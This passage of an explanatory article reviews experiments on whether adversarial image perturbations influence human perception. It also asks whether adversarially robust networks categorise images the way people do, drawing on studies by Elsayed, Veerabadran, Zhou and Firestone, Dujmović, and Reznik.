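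Elsayed and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 32 levels, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet. They wanted people to be able to notice the perturbation but still give the same answer if they had time to look. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its contrast and detail but stops it lining up with the animal. Two networks that were not used to make the perturbations classified 6% to 17% of the attacked images correctly, and 85% to 95% of the control images.

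People also made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the control images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which republished the same experiment with more statistics, reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the two networks, the increase was 72 to 89 points.

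People might have made more mistakes because the perturbation hid something important, such as the cat's face. So Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the perturbation's category significantly more than half the time, and hiding parts of the aeroplane would not explain this bias. The bias was significant only among quick answers.

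Hiding may still account for some of the mistakes on cats and dogs. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog part with 50 people and no time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% for attacked images and 8.9% for the control. If brief exposure were the only cause, this difference should have disappeared.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, which are closer to those in research on networks. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, they might see an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat. The omelette itself gives no reason to prefer either version, so even a weak influence from the perturbation can affect the choice.

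In other blocks of trials, people chose which version looked more like a truck. They tended to switch to the other image, so they weren't just picking the noisier or sharper one. Across the four budgets, the choices of 389 people matched the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than guessing would. Two similar experiments, one with a mirrored perturbation as a control, also found a small but reliable bias.

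With a budget of only 2 levels, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network that had not helped to make the perturbations matched on 85.3%. To compare the two, suppose that a person or network follows the perturbation on a share q of trials and guesses on the rest. The share of matching choices is then

q + (1 − q) / 2 = (1 + q) / 2

For people, q is 4%, and for the network it is about 71%.

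This bias is also very different from a confident wrong answer. People leaned slightly one way when they had to choose between two strange options, but they made few mistakes naming a single perturbed image, even at 16 levels. A network under attack ranks the wrong category first, often with high probability, although the correct one is available.

Veerabadran and colleagues also used unusual perturbations, designed to fool six networks at once and to keep working when the image was rotated, resized or shifted. The results are therefore evidence about patterns that many networks share, not about "adversarial bugs", which exploit the peculiarities of one network. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that perturbations made to work on more networks or from more viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful to people.

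The relabelling experiment suggests that shared perturbations contain real features of photographs, which would help explain why people also respond to them a little. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images. They also compared perturbations from CNNs and ViTs, and people more often chose the ViT version as more like the target category. This may be because the ViT perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, but edge strength correlated only weakly (0.16) with people's choices.

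### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a network will label an adversarial image. Guessing the label is different from being fooled, since someone may guess that a program would call a round golden blob a "bagel" without thinking it is one.

Their first experiments used "fooling images", patterns made from scratch that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. People saw AlexNet's label for each of 48 patterns beside a random label from the same set, and picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Later experiments included patterns resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-generated pictures of objects with misleading surfaces.

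For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people matched the network more often than guessing would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people matched the network on average.

| Images and task | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
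| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the network's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
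| Objects with misleading surfaces | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most with 48 options. Someone who guesses will match the network on one image in 48 on average, so two matches are enough to be above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as agreeing with the network. Someone who guesses has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of people would count as agreeing if everyone guessed. The actual figures were 88% and 90%, so people did much better than guessing. But none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on as many as half of the images.

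Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough cues such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. They tested this in a new experiment with ten patterns and four labels for each. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the other labels also suited the pattern, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a bright orange curve that the network called "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had chosen its labels from all 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence.

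That is a harsh test, because the researchers picked the tempting alternatives by eye. In another experiment that avoids this problem, they made their own static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and showed people three at a time with photographs of the target category. People picked the right image no more often than chance, both overall and for each individual image. The success of Zhou and Firestone's participants with static-like images therefore doesn't extend to all such images.

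An image that fools many networks in the same way may not fool people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the answer choices included tempting alternatives, two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10%.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda. They suggest that the human eye can't resolve such small changes. If so, the difference between people and networks may lie in eyesight rather than in how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because many contain patterns that people can easily see. The orange curve is one of these, so eyesight doesn't explain it, though it is a reasonable explanation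 for the panda.

### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

Adversarial training makes a network depend less on faint patterns, so it might also make the network classify images more like people do. Some evidence suggests that it does. In *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to design images that also changed people's answers. Reznik and colleagues cite this and related work, including a 2020 experiment in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made small images that ordinary and robust networks classified differently. People's answers tended to match the robust network's.

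This evidence shows that people and robust networks respond to some of the same changes, but not that they divide images into categories in the same way. Adding a muzzle and floppy ears to a picture of a cat may make both more likely to answer "dog", but one may switch after a much smaller change than the other.

To test this more directly, Reznik and colleagues set robust networks against each other. They took four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For each image, they chose two networks and gave each a different target category, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. They then looked for an image x that minimised

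−log f₁(lion | x) − log f₂(race car | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. If the first network gives "lion" 90% and the second gives "race car" 80%, the sum is 0.33. If the second network gives "race car" only 1%, the sum is 4.7. It is low only when both networks are confident and disagree.

Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates images from a list of numbers, because changing pixels directly might have produced meaningless noise. A search program tried 22 lists at a time, moved towards those with the lowest sums and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. The results contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous. The program produced three images for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ways to assign two of eight categories, giving 1,008 in total.

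Sixty people each judged 168 images, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two target categories, without a time limit, and said how certain they were. The next table shows how often each network's answer matched a person's on the images made against that network.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

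A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too confusing to classify. People's agreement with the networks stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer, and when people said they were certain.

The design means that the four figures in the table must average 50%, however good the networks are. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so if people agree with one on 58% of the pair's images, they agree with the other on 42%.

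None of the four networks stood out as a much better model of people than the others. Their real scores were all close to 50%, whereas a network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed it. The scores don't measure how often the networks agree with people in general.

### Why disagreement looks worse on selected images

Suppose two networks each agree with people on 95% of everyday photographs and never make a mistake on the same one. They would disagree with each other on 10% of the photographs. If they were tested only on that 10%, each would agree with people half the time. The result would be the same if each network agreed with people on 99.9% of everyday photographs and they were tested only on the ones where they disagreed with each other.

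Reznik and colleagues selected even more strongly than this, because they searched for images on which the networks disagreed confidently. Networks that the search did not target agreed with people more often. Each of the four networks agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of the images made against the other three. Seventeen further robust networks from RobustBench averaged 67.3% agreement with people on all 1,008 images, while two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time.

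The 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference between people and robust networks, since nobody had designed the images against those 17. It probably still overstates the everyday difference, because on every image at least one robust network disagrees with most people (unless people are evenly split), and other robust networks may share its weaknesses. People also had an advantage, because no one can yet search for images that exploit a particular person's weaknesses, which Reznik and colleagues acknowledge may exist.

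Among the 17 networks, neither accuracy on ordinary photographs nor accuracy under attack correlated significantly with how often a network agreed with people, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training only controls a network's answers close to its training photographs, here within 4 levels per pixel value. It does not directly control where "lion" ends and "race car" begins among images further away. This would explain how a robust network can respond to many of the same changes as people and still put the boundary somewhere else.

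### Are these errors failures to see?

When an imperceptible perturbation fools a network, the network is giving far too much weight to pixel differences of one or two intensity levels, which people can't make out. This is nearly the opposite of failing to see something in the image. People seem to pick up a trace of the same signal, but the visible object almost always outweighs it.

Zhou and Firestone observe that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one, a distinction a classifier can't express when it labels a fooling image. It has to divide 100% among its categories, and "nothing recognisable" isn't one of them. That makes "bagel" a less absurd answer for a golden blob, but it doesn't justify high confidence, since a network could give each of its 1,000 categories about 0.1%.

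Reznik and colleagues' images are not photographs of a real lion or race car, so they have no true category, and the only standard is the answer most people give. A network that classifies an image differently places the boundary between the categories elsewhere, but it has not necessarily missed any detail. The difference matters if the network is meant to replace human judgement or serve as a model of human vision.

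"Failure to see" is a better description when a network can't use something clearly visible in the image, as when ResNet-50 failed on most of the visual anagrams. People are also much better than networks at naming objects by shape when the texture is misleading. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) found this again with computer-generated objects in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*.
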